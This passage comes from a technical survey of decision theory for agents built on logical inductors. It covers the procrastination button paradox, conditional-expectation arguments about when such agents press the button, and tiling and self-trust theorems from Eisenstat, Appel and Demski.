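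Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with a daily auction. Each hypothesis can bid no more than it promises and no more than it has. The highest bidder decides the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a daily allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i on day n. Suppose the first hypothesis recommends 5 and promises 0.5, while the second recommends 10 and promises 1. After four days of allowance, the second has 0.52 and can outbid the first. It pays 0.52 and receives 1, so the next day it can bid 1, which the first can't match. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so a hypothesis can keep losing auctions to lower promises only if its losses in tests also grow without limit. But the total allowance paid out per day shrinks towards 0, which keeps the agent from overestimating in the long run.

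The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, and the paper proves that the same amount is not enough. The agent also learns to handle facts it can't compute. Suppose one option gives a reward equal to a distant binary digit of pi, and the other gives a known reward x. If no program available to the agent can predict the digits better than chance, the agent learns to choose the digit when x is below 0.5 and the known reward when x is above 0.5.

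If an efficient program can identify an option and a minimum reward that the option guarantees whenever the agent takes it, the agent's average reward will in the limit be at least that minimum. This is why the agent takes only one box in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, where an accurate predictor ensures that doing so is rewarded. The guarantee is much weaker in Garrabrant's version, where taking 5 is certain to bring only 0.005 because the agent may have been expected to take 10. When two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma, they can learn to cooperate, but the theory also allows outcomes hardly better than mutual defection.

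Oesterheld and colleagues considered maximising expected utility with a logical inductor and rejected it for Garrabrant's reason. Randomising actions would help, but they don't think a theory of rationality should require randomisation, partly because minimising regret can mean accepting lower rewards. Their own agent has no guarantee about its performance on any particular day, and it aims only at the current day's reward. It also has to receive that reward to learn, so it cannot learn from V in the button problem if nobody ever presses the button and nothing reveals this.

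### Choosing before the facts are known

Garrabrant's second obstacle arises when the agent knows something that it would have done better to ignore. Let b_n be a random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, that the agent can see but a much more powerful predictor can't. The utility is U_n = (A_n + b_n × 100 × Q_n(A_n = 5 | b_n = 0))/1000, where Q_n stands for the predictor's probabilities. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor thinks it would have taken 5 had the bit been 0. Taking 5 when the bit is 0 and 10 when it is 1 would give an average utility of 0.0575, against 0.01 for always taking 10. LIDT nevertheless takes 10 almost always, because when the bit is 0 the prediction doesn't affect its utility, and when the bit is 1 it can no longer change what it would have done had the bit been 0. Updateless decision theory solves such problems by choosing a plan for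 both cases from the beliefs the agent had before it saw the bit. Nobody knew how to do this with a logical inductor, whose early beliefs don't work as a prior that the agent can return to. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* proposes choosing the strategy with the best average result over a sequence of similar problems, but the answer then depends on which sequence one picks. Before it sees the bit, a LIDT agent would want to commit itself to taking 5 if the bit is 0, rather than leave that decision to a later self that still uses LIDT.

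## 2021: the argument that the agent presses the button

The claim that LIDT escapes the procrastination paradox comes from the comments under Abram Demski's post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, published by April 2021. The post is about how an agent should judge actions it doesn't take. The button came up while Demski and Vanessa Kosoy were discussing the merits of logical induction. Kosoy helped develop infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses describe only part of their environment.

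Demski brought up the button as a simple goal that logical induction can deal with, and Kosoy replied that she hadn't seen such a result. He conceded that he had "less a positive result, more a framework" for saying which expectations are reasonable. He then gave a one-paragraph argument that LIDT eventually presses the button if its logic is sound. When Kosoy asked what LIDT was, he defined it as picking a bounded logically uncertain variable as the utility and comparing its expectations conditional on each action. His definition omits coherence, exploration and ties, which all affect whether the argument works.

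### The argument

Demski argues by contradiction. His paragraph is compressed, so the table shows which steps he wrote and which ones complete the argument.

| Step | Reason | In Demski's comment? |
|---|---|---|
| Suppose no agent ever presses. Then G is false | Definition of G | Yes |
| T does not prove G | T is sound | Only as the condition that the agent's logic is sound |
| P_∞(G) is below 1 | Non-dogmatism | Yes, without the name of the theorem |
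| The value of waiting settles at P_∞(G) | The inductor learns that the agent waits | No, he says only that this value can't approach 1 |
| The value of pressing approaches 1 | "If the agent presses, then G" is a theorem | Yes, but he doesn't derive it |
| On some day pressing looks better, so the agent presses, which contradicts the first line | The LIDT rule | Yes |

Demski argues that the agents could wait forever only if the probability of a later press, given that today's agent waits, approached 1 faster than the probability of G given that today's agent presses. He doesn't think this can happen, because if nobody ever presses, the inductor always keeps some probability on "nobody ever presses".

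His comment doesn't explain why the value of waiting settles at P_∞(G), but this follows from the original theorems. If every agent waits, T proves "A_n = wait" for each n, and therefore that V × 1(A_n = wait) equals V. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor's expectations satisfy such equations in the limit. The expectation of V × 1(A_n = wait) therefore approaches P_∞(G), while the probability of waiting approaches 1. If P_∞(G) is 0.98, the value of waiting also settles at 0.98.

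The remaining doubt of 0.02 could be much smaller. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, how far the limiting probability of an undecided sentence stays from 0 and 1 depends on the sentence's complexity. G contains the agent's whole program, so it may be very complex. The size of the doubt doesn't matter here as long as the value of pressing approaches 1.

### When a press has almost no probability

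That is the argument's weak step. The inductor learns "if the agent presses, then G", in the sense that its probability approaches 1. But if the agent never presses, the probability of pressing approaches 0, so the value of pressing becomes a ratio of two tiny numbers.

Suppose these are the prices on some day:

| | Press | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the action | 0.0010 | 0.9990 |
| Probability of the action and G | 0.0009 | 0.9790 |
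| Conditional expectation of V | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The agent waits. The inductor has nearly learned that pressing guarantees G, since it assigns a probability of only 0.0001 to "the agent presses and G is false". This small error still reduces the value of pressing by a tenth. Another commenter on the post, discussing counterfactuals in general, said that one shouldn't put much trust in a conditional probability that comes from dividing one small probability by another.

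Void bets can let the error persist, as they did for the agent that takes $5 every day. A rich trader sells contracts for 90 cents each that pay V if the agent presses, and refunds the buyers every day because the agent waits. The trader can even set its price at half the value of waiting that day. The agent would then keep waiting even if it came to think that nobody would ever press.

A rival could instead sell shares in "the agent presses and G is false". These shares eventually become worthless, so the rival keeps whatever it sold them for. If the probability of pressing on day n is 1/n² and that of pressing with G true is 0.9/n², which gives roughly the prices above on day 32, each share sells for 0.1/n² dollars. If the deductive process takes a day to prove that pressing implies G, the rival risks almost $1 on each share until then. Selling one share a day forever earns the rival about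 16 cents in total. That isn't exploitation, so the logical induction criterion permits these prices.

If the proof appears before the day's trading, the rival risks nothing and can sell any number of shares it can write down. On day 20 it could sell 2^20 shares, about a million, and earn $262. Its gains would have no limit, so no logical inductor can have these prices. The error has to shrink faster than 1/2^n, and by the same reasoning faster than 1/2^(n²). The agent can then keep undervaluing the press only if the probability of pressing shrinks at least as fast, and none of the theorems used so far rules that out.

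The short proof usually arrives in time. "An agent presses on some day" follows from "the agent presses on day n" in a single logical step. If T uses digits to represent numbers, the proof's length grows only with the number of digits in n, while the standard deductive process allows n characters on day n.

Garrabrant and colleagues show that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence gives a logical inductor for T with that sentence as an extra axiom. If this theorem applied here, prices conditional on a press would have to respect T's theorems too, which might repair the step. It does not apply, because the condition "A_n = press" is a different sentence every day. Also, if the agent never presses, every one of these sentences is refutable, so adding any of them to T as an axiom would make T inconsistent.

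### What coherence adds

Eisenstat's remedy for the choice between $5 and $10 also removes the difficulty here. If prices are coherent each day and every revealed sentence has probability 1, the proof that pressing guarantees G makes a bet on "the agent presses and G is false" worthless.

Write p for P_n(A_n = press) and g for P_n(G). The conditional expectations of V are simply the conditional probabilities of G. Once the short proof has appeared, "the agent presses and G" has probability p, which leaves g − p for "the agent waits and G". The two values are

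*E_n[V | A_n = press] = p/p = 1*

*E_n[V | A_n = wait] = (g − p)/(1 − p)*

The first value now stays the same however small the probability of pressing is. With g at 0.98 and p at 0.001, waiting is worth 0.979/0.999, slightly less than 0.98. The second value is below 1 whenever g is below 1. The decision rule is therefore to press unless the agent is completely certain of G.

This gives a shorter argument than Demski's:

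1. Suppose no agent ever presses. Then G is false, and since T is sound, T does not prove G.
2. By non-dogmatism P_∞(G) is below 1, so from some day on P_n(G) is below 1 too.
3. Take such a day after the short proof has appeared. Pressing is worth 1 and waiting is worth less, so the agent presses, which contradicts line 1.

The only soundness the argument requires is that T proves no false sentence of the form "on some day, this happens", since G has that form.

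Kosoy told Demski that she would like to see a rigorous theorem about LIDT and problems like this. The three lines above come close to one for the plain button problem, but they need the additional assumption that the inductor is coherent every day.

### Ties and early proofs of G

If g is 1, pressing and waiting are both worth 1, and the decision depends on how the program breaks ties. The three-line argument works under any tie-breaking rule, because it shows that there is a day with no tie. The rule still affects what happens on other days.

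An agent whose program waits when there is a tie will wait even if it is certain that it will press today, if it uses the convention that an action with probability 0 has value 1. Its certainty that it will press makes it certain of G, so pressing has value 1. Waiting has probability 0, so it also has value 1, and the agent waits because the two actions tie. The agent can't keep making this mistake forever, because the inductor would learn from the agent's record that it waits.

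A proof of G produces a tie as well. From the day it appears, these agents are certain of G and never press again. If T is sound, an agent must therefore already have pressed by then. (If a timer also presses the button on day 1,000, G may have a short proof from the start. All the agents may then wait, and they are right to.)

If T is unsound, the agents can fail just as the proof-based agents did. Suppose T belongs to the endless chain of theories in which each proves the next one sound. T is consistent, but it falsely proves that a later agent presses. Once that proof appears, P_n(G) is 1, and every agent from then on waits. If no agent has pressed before then, none ever will. Logical induction does not prevent this, because a logical inductor assigns probability 1 to whatever the deductive process outputs.

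Now suppose ties favour pressing. If T proves G, a tie occurs once the proof appears, so the agent presses and G is true. This reasoning can be formalised in T, so T proves "if T proves G, then G". By Löb's theorem, which caused trouble for the proof-based agents, T proves G. The agent will therefore eventually find the proof, and will press if nobody has pressed by then. The program must also press by default if the revealed sentences ever contradict each other, since no coherent prices exist in that case. If pressing slightly reduced the agent's utility, the argument would fail, because the agent would wait whenever it had a proof of G.

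Agents that wait at ties have a different relation to Löb's theorem. Let T be ZFC. The three-line argument uses soundness only to conclude that T doesn't prove G, and it is ordinary mathematics, so ZFC should be able to carry it out:

1. ZFC proves "if ZFC does not prove G, then G".
2. ZFC also proves "if G, then ZFC proves G", because running the agents up to the first press gives a proof.
3. Together, these two statements imply "ZFC proves G".

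An agent can therefore be certain that ZFC proves G before anyone has found a proof of G. The trust step would then lead it to conclude that G is true, so it would wait. Without that step, it can still doubt G, and this doubt makes it press the button.

### Exploration and other ways to value a press

If the agent explores whenever an action's probability falls below ε, it presses the button whatever V is. This rule also limits how much an error can change the value of pressing. If ε is 0.01, the agent compares expectations only when pressing has a probability of at least 0.01, so an error of 0.0001 changes that value by at most 0.01.

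But *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* points out that an exploring agent would also eventually press a button that destroys the world. The post therefore favors exploring for the value of information, where an agent tries something because it expects to use what it learns. This gives no extra reason to press in the button problem, because after one press V is already 1 and no later decision can benefit from what the agent has learned.

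The post also considers agents that judge actions by separate beliefs about what would happen, which it calls counterfactuals. In the most permissive version, these beliefs have to be right only about the action the agent actually takes. An agent that waits could therefore believe that G would be false if it pressed, and it might never press, although T proves in one step that pressing makes G true. Demski rejects this version because a bookmaker can take money from an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. His own proposal would make the two agree in the long run, but probably only where the agent gets good feedback, and an agent that never presses gets no feedback about pressing.

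The post also describes a conditional bet that the market treats as a basic contract, with a refund if the condition fails. Its price would not have to respond to a proof that the condition implies the outcome. Demski wants this because an agent facing Troll Bridge could then keep crossing even if it found a proof that crossing is bad. For the button, however, the value of pressing goes to 1 because the price responds to such a proof. Without that response, a rich trader could again hold the value down with void bets. Demski expects that agents using these contracts would still need a rule that forces them to explore. If so, that rule would make them press the button.

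### When there is something to gain by waiting

Demski also considered agents with another reason to put off pressing. He thought they might never press if they were confident of a later press and always had something better to do in the meantime. The second condition seemed hard to satisfy, so he guessed that one might be able to prove that these agents press too. He didn't work out a case, but two examples show what his guess depends on.

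In the first, each agent gets 0.9 if G is true and 0.1 if it waits today. Pressing is worth 0.9. If the probability of G given waiting is 0.98, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 = 0.982. The agent waits whenever this probability is above 8/9. Non-dogmatism keeps the probability below 1 in the limit, but it can still stay above 8/9, so every agent may wait.

In the second example all agents share one utility, as in the original problem. The utility includes 0.9 if G is true and a bonus of 0.1/2^n for each day n on which the agent waits. The bonuses add up to 0.1 if everyone waits. Suppose P_n(G) settles at 0.98 and the deductive process has revealed that the first three agents waited. Pressing raises the expected utility from G by at least 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. The agent loses at most the bonuses from day 4 onwards, which total 0.0125, so it presses.

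The agents in the second example press because the total bonus is bounded, so the bonuses still to be gained by waiting eventually become smaller than the loss from the agent's doubt. This holds for any P_∞(G) below 1. Demski's guess is right for a single bounded utility of this kind, but it fails if each agent gets a fresh bonus of the same size.

### Rewards that grow with the wait

Now suppose that the payoff is 1 − 1/(n + 1) if the first press comes on day n, and 0 if nobody ever presses.

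A coherent LIDT agent still presses at some point. If nobody ever pressed, the expected payment from waiting would converge to at most P_∞(G), because the payment never exceeds V. That limit is below 1, and the payment for pressing approaches 1, so pressing would eventually have the larger payment.

Suppose the agent values waiting at a constant 0.98 and knows that nobody has pressed yet. On day 49 a press pays 1 − 1/50 = 0.98, which is a tie. On day 50 it pays 1 − 1/51, about 0.9804, so the agent presses. Other values of waiting give other days, if the agent waits at ties:

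| Value of waiting | Day of the press | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.909 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.980 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.999 |

A more optimistic agent waits longer to press the button and gets more. There is no best possible choice, but each of these agents does better than one that waits forever.

The agent doesn't need to know what all its predecessors did. Suppose the deductive process has shown only that the first 60 agents waited. Then the first press can't come before day 61, so the agent can prove that pressing today ensures a payment of at least 61/62 (about 0.984), which is more than 0.98.

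The argument fails if the reward has no upper limit. Suppose pressing on day n pays n dollars. The agent thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that anybody presses later, but expects the payment in that case to be 20n dollars. Waiting is then worth 2n dollars, twice as much as pressing. If the agent reasons this way every day, it never presses, even though each day it is 90 percent sure that waiting will leave it with nothing.

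Waiting can even have an infinite expected value. If a later press pays $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8 and so on, each possibility adds $1 to the expectation, so waiting is worth more than pressing on any particular day. In the bounded problem, the value of pressing reaches or approaches a ceiling that the value of waiting stays below, but here there is no such ceiling.

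Rescaling the payments to fit between 0 and 1 restores the argument but changes the agent's preferences. With the dollar payments, the agent prefers a gamble with equal chances of pressing on day 99 and never pressing, worth $49.50, to pressing on day 9 for sure, worth $9. If a press on day n is instead worth 1 − 1/(n + 1), the agent prefers the sure press, worth 0.9, to the gamble, worth 0.495.

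### Why there is no deadline

The argument shows that the agent presses the button on some day, but not which day. Non-dogmatism concerns the limit of P_n(G), so the agent could be certain of G for a very long time before it starts to doubt G.

There is also no deadline for the first press that holds for all logical inductors. For any day N, one can change an inductor's prices up to day N so that P_n(G) is 1. It is still a logical inductor, since the definition allows finitely many days of bad prices, and the prices can be coherent throughout. An agent that waits at ties will then wait through day N. For a particular inductor, one can find the day of the first press by running the agents until one presses.

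The lack of a deadline is harmless in the original problem but serious when later presses are worth less or the days run out. If day 100 is the last day, the argument doesn't guarantee that any agent presses. The final agent might be wrongly certain that an earlier one pressed if the deductive process hasn't yet revealed what the earlier agents did. Proof-based agents without the trust step do better because they press unless they have a proof.

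### Kosoy's doubts about the goal

Kosoy questioned whether a theory of rationality needs to handle this problem. She leaned towards finitism or constructivism. Finitists are wary of infinite totalities, and constructivists are wary of claims that something exists when there is no way to find it. She was therefore sceptical of utilities that, like V, depend on an endless search.

Demski replied that one can describe such a preference clearly, so a designer who wants an AI system to learn human values shouldn't rule it out in advance. V is also limit-computable, since a program can output 0 until the agent presses the button and 1 from then on. Demski thinks of human values as the endpoint of long philosophical reflection, which may also be limit-computable without being computable.

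Kosoy agreed that a theory should allow as many goals as possible, but she gave little weight to arguments from the nature of human values. She suggested that human values might already be fixed and that philosophical deliberation might be only a show people put on for strategic reasons. She would change her mind if a theory kept all the advantages of infra-Bayesianism and allowed more goals. Demski didn't claim that logical induction was such a theory, but he suspected that a broader theory could contain both logical induction and infra-Bayesianism.

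She also asked why an agent should care whether imaginary traders could exploit it if no one can actually make those trades. This objection bears more directly on the pressing argument, because the agent's doubt about G comes from such a trader, which bets against G whenever G's price gets too close to 1. If nobody ever presses and T never refutes G, this bet never pays out, and the trader is rich only in the sense that its shares would be valuable in some plausible worlds. Demski accepted this as a weakness of the approach but defended the approach by its results, since arguments about exploitation lead to many properties that seem desirable for other reasons. The button is a fair example, because the doubt that the trader enforces also makes the agent press.

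### How the procedures compare

| Procedure | Does anyone press? | Why | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-checking agents that all use ZFC | Yes, on day 1 | They can't prove that a later agent presses | What ZFC proves about programs is true |
| Proof-checking agents whose theory vouches for itself | No | The trust step lets each prove that a later agent presses | None, as the theory is inconsistent |
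| A finite ladder of weaker and weaker theories | Yes | The agent with the lowest theory can't rely on a successor | The theories are sound |
| An endless chain in which each theory proves the next sound | No | Every agent has a valid proof of a false claim | Each theory extends Peano arithmetic, and a program can generate the chain |
| Fallenstein's chain, in which each theory proves the next consistent | Yes | An agent that waits is right that a later one presses | ZFC is consistent |
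| Agents with a reflective oracle | Perhaps | Some oracles support a belief in later presses that never happen | The agents don't discount later presses |
| Agents that choose with random errors | Yes, with probability 1 | Each has at least an even chance of pressing | Equal starting weights and independent errors |
| LIDT with only the logical induction criterion | Not guaranteed | The value of pressing can be a misleading ratio of tiny numbers | T is sound |
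| LIDT with coherent prices each day | Yes, on an unknown day | Pressing is worth 1, and doubt about G makes waiting worth less | T is sound, "if the agent presses, then G" has a short proof, and revealed sentences have probability 1 |
| LIDT with exploration | Yes, on an unknown day | The rule forces a press when pressing becomes too improbable | T is consistent; V can be anything |

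## 2018–2026: whether such an agent can trust its successors

The proof-checking agents that used only ZFC pressed the button on day 1 because they couldn't rely on anyone else, and for the same reason they couldn't approve a useful rewrite of themselves. LIDT improves on them only if it can also leave decisions to later agents of its own kind. Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify it, the first doesn't prefer to do so. An agent tiles if at each moment it trusts its later selves in this sense.

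Stuart Armstrong is credited with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This suggested that agents that use probabilities might trust their successors more easily, though Armstrong gave no positive result.

### What a logical inductor expects of its later prices

By Theorem 4.12.1 of "Logical Induction", the inductor's expectation of a quantity on day n gets ever closer to its prediction, also made on day n, of what that expectation will be on a later day f(n). The later day can be n + 1, 2n, 2^n or any other that a program can compute fast enough. Suppose the inductor thinks on day 100 that its price for a sentence S on day 200 is equally likely to be 60 cents or 90 cents. Its price on day 100 should then be about 75 cents. If the price were 50 cents, traders would buy a share in S and expect to sell it for 25 cents more.

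The self-trust theorem (4.12.4) connects later prices with truth. Roughly, it amounts to this:

*Given that its probability for S on day f(n) will be above p, the inductor's probability for S on day n is at least about p.*

Suppose that on day 100 the inductor gives probability 0.5 to "the price of S on day 200 is above 90 cents". It must then give at least about 0.45 to "the price is above 90 cents and S is true", so that the probability of S given the high price is at least about 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. The exact theorem avoids the division by comparing 0.45 with 0.9 × 0.5, up to an error that shrinks on later days. If the high price had a probability of only 0.0001, the guarantee would be "at least about 0.00009", and an error of 0.0001 would make it useless. Estimates of the value of pressing the button have the same problem when the agent almost never presses it.

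The theorem also has to give only partial weight to prices just above the threshold. Let S be the sentence "on day 200 the price of this sentence is below 80 cents". If the price turns out to be above 80 cents, S is false, so anyone who knew the price would be above 80 cents would give S probability 0, not 0.8. With a margin of 5 cents, a price of 81 cents counts for one fifth, and prices from 85 cents up count in full. Logical inductors price such self-referential sentences ever closer to the threshold (Theorem 4.11.2), so the cases where S is priced above 80 cents end up with almost no weight.

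This kind of trust doesn't recreate the paradox. For the proof-based agents, Löb's theorem turned permission to rely on a proof of H_(n+1) into a proof of H_(n+1). The inductor can raise its probability for G only as far as it already expects a high price for G later. If it expects a price of 30 cents tomorrow, its price today should be about 30 cents. Prices of 98 cents on both days are equally consistent with this kind of trust. Certainty on both days would be consistent with it too, but non-dogmatism rules out a limit of 1 unless T proves G.

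Trusting a later self's beliefs is also a weaker condition than trusting its actions. In Garrabrant's hidden-bit problem, a LIDT agent accepts what its later self will believe but still prefers to bind that self's choice.

### Trust in limiting prices

Theorem 4.12.1 applies to later days that a program can compute, but the argument for pressing depends on the limit P_∞(G). In *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, Garrabrant (2016) asks whether a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic can have two properties for every sentence. The first is that Peano arithmetic proves that the sentence's limiting probability exists. The second is that the inductor's expectation of that limit approaches its current probability for the sentence. The second property doesn't follow from Theorem 4.12.1, because the limit need not be computable.

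To show how it can fail, Garrabrant adds a line to the standard algorithm that sets all prices to 0 forever if the revealed sentences ever contradict each other. This never happens, because Peano arithmetic is consistent. But the extra line lets Peano arithmetic prove that every price has a limit, because the prices settle whether or not a contradiction appears.

The price of the sentence 1 = 1 approaches $1. Peano arithmetic proves that the limit of this price is 1 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The inductor's expectation of the limit therefore approaches its probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which stays strictly between 0 and 1. If that probability settles at 0.7, the inductor becomes practically certain that 1 = 1, but the expected value it assigns to its final probability for 1 = 1 settles at 0.7.

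A commenter tried to build a better inductor, whose deductive process would respond to a contradiction by continuing with a different, consistent set of sentences, so that Peano arithmetic could prove that the prices always converge sensibly. The proof also needed Peano arithmetic to show, for all but finitely many days, that the price is already close to its limit. But a theory can prove that prices eventually settle without proving that they have settled by any particular day. The commenter later marked that step of the proof as false and thought the construction was probably broken.

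The argument that the agent presses the button holds even without an answer, because the agent just compares the day's prices, and only the person making the argument reasons about P_∞(G). An agent that had to judge an infinite sequence of successors by their beliefs in the limit would need more than those prices.

### Eisenstat's tiling theorem

Sam Eisenstat proved a theorem about when an agent with a logical inductor prefers its own future choices to those of another program. Alex Appel (listed as Diffractor in LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* index) wrote up the theorem in 2018 and listed obstacles to extending it.

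Each day the agent takes action 0 or 1. A utility function U turns the infinite list of actions into a number between 0 and 1. On day t the agent applies U to the actions so far, a candidate for today's action, and a description of whatever its program will do from tomorrow on. It takes the candidate with the higher expected utility.

Here the agent inserts 0 into a formula instead of conditioning on "the agent takes 0", as LIDT does. The value of an action it never takes is then no longer a ratio of two tiny numbers, and the agent can work out afterwards what it should have done.

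U must be computable and, as in Fallenstein's suggestion to Taylor, continuous. Once the first t actions are fixed, the utility can still vary by at most δ(t), which shrinks towards 0.

Continuity would make a careless theorem trivial. Late actions change the utility so little that every program's choices look equally good in the limit. Eisenstat's theorem therefore magnifies the differences as they shrink. Suppose the days have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so that everything from day 10 onwards can change the total by at most 1/512. Another program's choices would gain 1/1024 over the agent's own. One suitable rescaling is

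*1/2 + (utility of the alternative − utility of the agent's own course)/(2 × 1/512)*

The agent's own course of action always scores 0.5. The alternative gains half of what is still at stake, so it scores 0.75 on any day, however small that gain is on the original scale.

Let B be a program that can work out its own choices quickly. Under the assumption below, the agent's expected rescaled gain from letting B choose the next few actions approaches zero or becomes negative. The number of actions must be fixed in advance.

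The assumption is that "whatever I do today" has the same expected utility as the particular action the agent does take, at least in the limit. This must hold even if some other program had chosen the last few actions. The two expectations must also approach each other at a rate that an efficient program can bound. For a single day, the proof is short:

1. By the assumption, "whatever I do today" is worth as much as the action the agent takes.
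2. By the decision rule, that action is worth at least as much as B's action.
3. A program can compute B's action quickly, so the inductor learns to value "B's action" the same as the specific action it stands for.

In the two-day case, the agent also has to consider its later self. By Theorem 4.12.1, its expectation today matches what it now expects its expectation to be tomorrow. Tomorrow, its decision rule will again lead it to prefer its own choice to B's, and because the expectations match, it can adopt that preference today. The same step extends the argument to each further day.

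### Where the proof breaks

Appel valued the proof largely because changing parts of it shows what blocks a general result. Inserting actions into a formula amounts to causal decision theory. An agent that does this takes the $10 and crosses the Troll Bridge, but it also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Conditioning on actions, as LIDT does, works badly for whole sequences of actions. If ten unusual actions are independent and the agent gives each a probability of 0.01, the sequence has a probability of 10^−20, so a tiny error in the prices determines what the sequence seems to be worth.

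B also can't base its choices on the inductor's prices, because the agent doesn't know what those prices will be and so can't work out what B would do. The theorem covers only programs that the agent can simulate in advance. This leaves out successors as capable as the agent, which are the ones the Vingean principle is about.

The traders also need a list of past actions. By day 30 there are more than a billion possible histories of 0s and 1s, and without the list traders have no reason to bet on the one that happened. Eisenstat's version gives them this list. If the agent instead forgets some of its past, it can no longer rely on what it will think later, because its later self will have less information.

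Some environments violate the assumption, such as one that simulates the agent and rewards every action except the one the agent takes. With two actions available, the agent learns to expect 0 from "whatever I do" but values each particular action at 1/2, because there is an even chance that it will take the other one.

The theorem also doesn't extend easily to a growing number of days. Each added day brings new equations that must hold approximately, and the agent may take on new equations faster than it learns the old ones. Appel compares the agent to a swimmer who is sure that anyone who kept swimming would reach a distant island, but who stays on land because he can't quite trust himself to keep going at every stroke.

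### V is not continuous

The button problem falls outside the theorem. As long as everyone waits, V can still be either 0 or 1, so δ(t) is 1 for every t. V also isn't computable from the list of actions, because a program reading an endless list of waits can never stop and report that nobody presses. Discounting would remove both problems by changing the goal.

An agent that inserts its actions into a formula would still press the button eventually if T is sound. With "press" inserted, the result is provably 1, so its expectation approaches 1 without any division. The rest of the 2021 argument then holds without its weak step, but it requires the agent to use causal decision theory and doesn't address trust.

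### Choosing the next program as well as the action

Appel's second attempt, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, goes back to conditioning on actions. Each day the agent chooses both an action and the program that will act the next day. The claim is that if the first program maximises expected utility, and ties favour keeping that design, every later program will maximise expected utility too. The proof needs four assumptions:

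| Assumption | A case in which it fails | Do logical inductors meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| "I take an action" is worth as much as the action the agent takes | A causal agent plays Matching Pennies against a strong predictor | Probably, in the limit |
| The environment doesn't treat an action worse because an expected-utility maximiser chose it | A predictor penalises whatever such an agent does | This depends on the environment |
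| The agent can compute what a rival program would do next and copy it | Only the rival knows the steps of a dance that earns a reward | Only for programs it has time to run |
| Given a fact that the agent will know by tomorrow, it trusts tomorrow's expectations | The fact never becomes known | Appel thought so but wasn't sure |

In the first row, the causal agent learns to choose at random. It values heads and tails at 0.5 each, because it might choose the other, but it expects 0 from "I take an action" because the predictor always wins. An evidential agent expects 0 in all three cases, so it meets the assumption, which favours LIDT.

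The third assumption matters because an agent that can copy a rival program's next action has no need to hand control to that program. If the agent can copy the rival only in part, handing over control is worth more than any particular action.

A commenter objected to the fourth assumption because a logical inductor never gives probability 1, even in the limit, to a true sentence that T can't prove. Appel replied that the proof uses only conditions about which action the next agent takes, and that the agent learns these on the same day. He added that he had become less confident about other conditions.

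Appel left a problem with exploration unresolved. The proof assumes that the later agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which an exploring agent sometimes doesn't do. Exploration, the rule that most easily gets the button pressed, therefore breaks this argument for trust. But without exploration, the conditional expectations in the proof can become meaningless or self-fulfilling. The proof also needs exact equations, which a logical inductor satisfies only approximately, although looking just one step ahead might keep errors from building up.

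Appel was unsure what such an agent would do in a version of the procrastination paradox where waiting brings a benefit, unlike in the basic button problem. In this version, the agent should wait as long as it can but still press the button at some point.

### Updateless agents that leave themselves alone

*Understanding Trust*, by Demski and his co-authors, sketches tiling results for updateless decision theory (UDT). The agents in these results choose using one fixed set of initial beliefs, while a LIDT agent changes its prices every day.

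One version, UDT 1.1, picks a complete plan for every possible observation at once. Here Demski and colleagues need only assume that the environment is fair, meaning that two plans that lead to the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. Any plan that involves self-modification then has an equally good counterpart in which the agent behaves the same way without modifying itself, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself (Theorem 1). Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because one enormous calculation settles everything in advance, so no part of the agent has to trust another.

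UDT 1.0 picks its response to each observation separately, so it has to take account of its other choices, and this can lead it to choose badly. Suppose an agent has to choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability 0.9 to its other choice being red, red is worth $4.50 and green only $1. It therefore chooses red, though green both times would be best, and it would gain from turning itself into UDT 1.1.

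Theorem 2 rules out such traps by assuming that if a complete plan is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that plan also looks at least as good as the agent's. Given this assumption and fairness, UDT 1.0 doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself, but the assumption is close to the conclusion.

Theorem 3 gets further with five assumptions:

- Limited Self-Modification: each modification changes the response to exactly one other observation and can't force further modifications.
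- Fine-Grained Fairness: forcing a response is worth the same as pretending to force it and then giving that response anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: if the agent's calculation of the best pair of actions determines the second action, the agent expects at least as much as the best pair is worth.
- Action Coordination: the second action that looks best by itself is also the one in the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0.

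By fairness, a modification that forces some second action is worth as much as a certain pair of ordinary actions, which is worth no more than the best pair. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects at least that much from letting the calculation choose the second action. By the last two assumptions, its later self will make that choice without any modification, so modifying brings no gain. Theorem 4, a variant in an appendix, replaces the third and fourth assumptions with similar ones.

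The agent in Theorem 3 doesn't need to know what it will do later, so the result satisfies the Vingean principle, but only barely. Demski and colleagues compare Faith in Joint Argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The proof also uses the agent's expectations about its own expectations without a worked-out theory of them.

The basic button problem doesn't test this kind of trust, because an agent that doubts its successors can press the button itself and get 1, so it never gains by changing them. But suppose today's agent can't reach the button and can only rewire tomorrow's agent to press it. If it gives G a probability of 0.98 when it leaves its successor alone, then leaving it alone is worth 0.98 and rewiring it is worth 1, so the agent prefers to rewire it. The doubt that makes LIDT press the button in the basic problem therefore gives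 it a reason to interfere with its successor in this one. The rewiring is a limited modification and we can take the environment to be fair, so by Theorem 3 at least one of the three assumptions about the agent's own reasoning must be false.

Demski and colleagues expect some limit on self-modification to remain even if the theorems improve, at least for agents that learn. Such an agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because on any given day some of the consequences are still to come.

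### What logical induction lacks

To make such theorems realistic, Demski and colleagues would replace the fixed, fully informed beliefs with something like a logical inductor, but they see two main obstacles.

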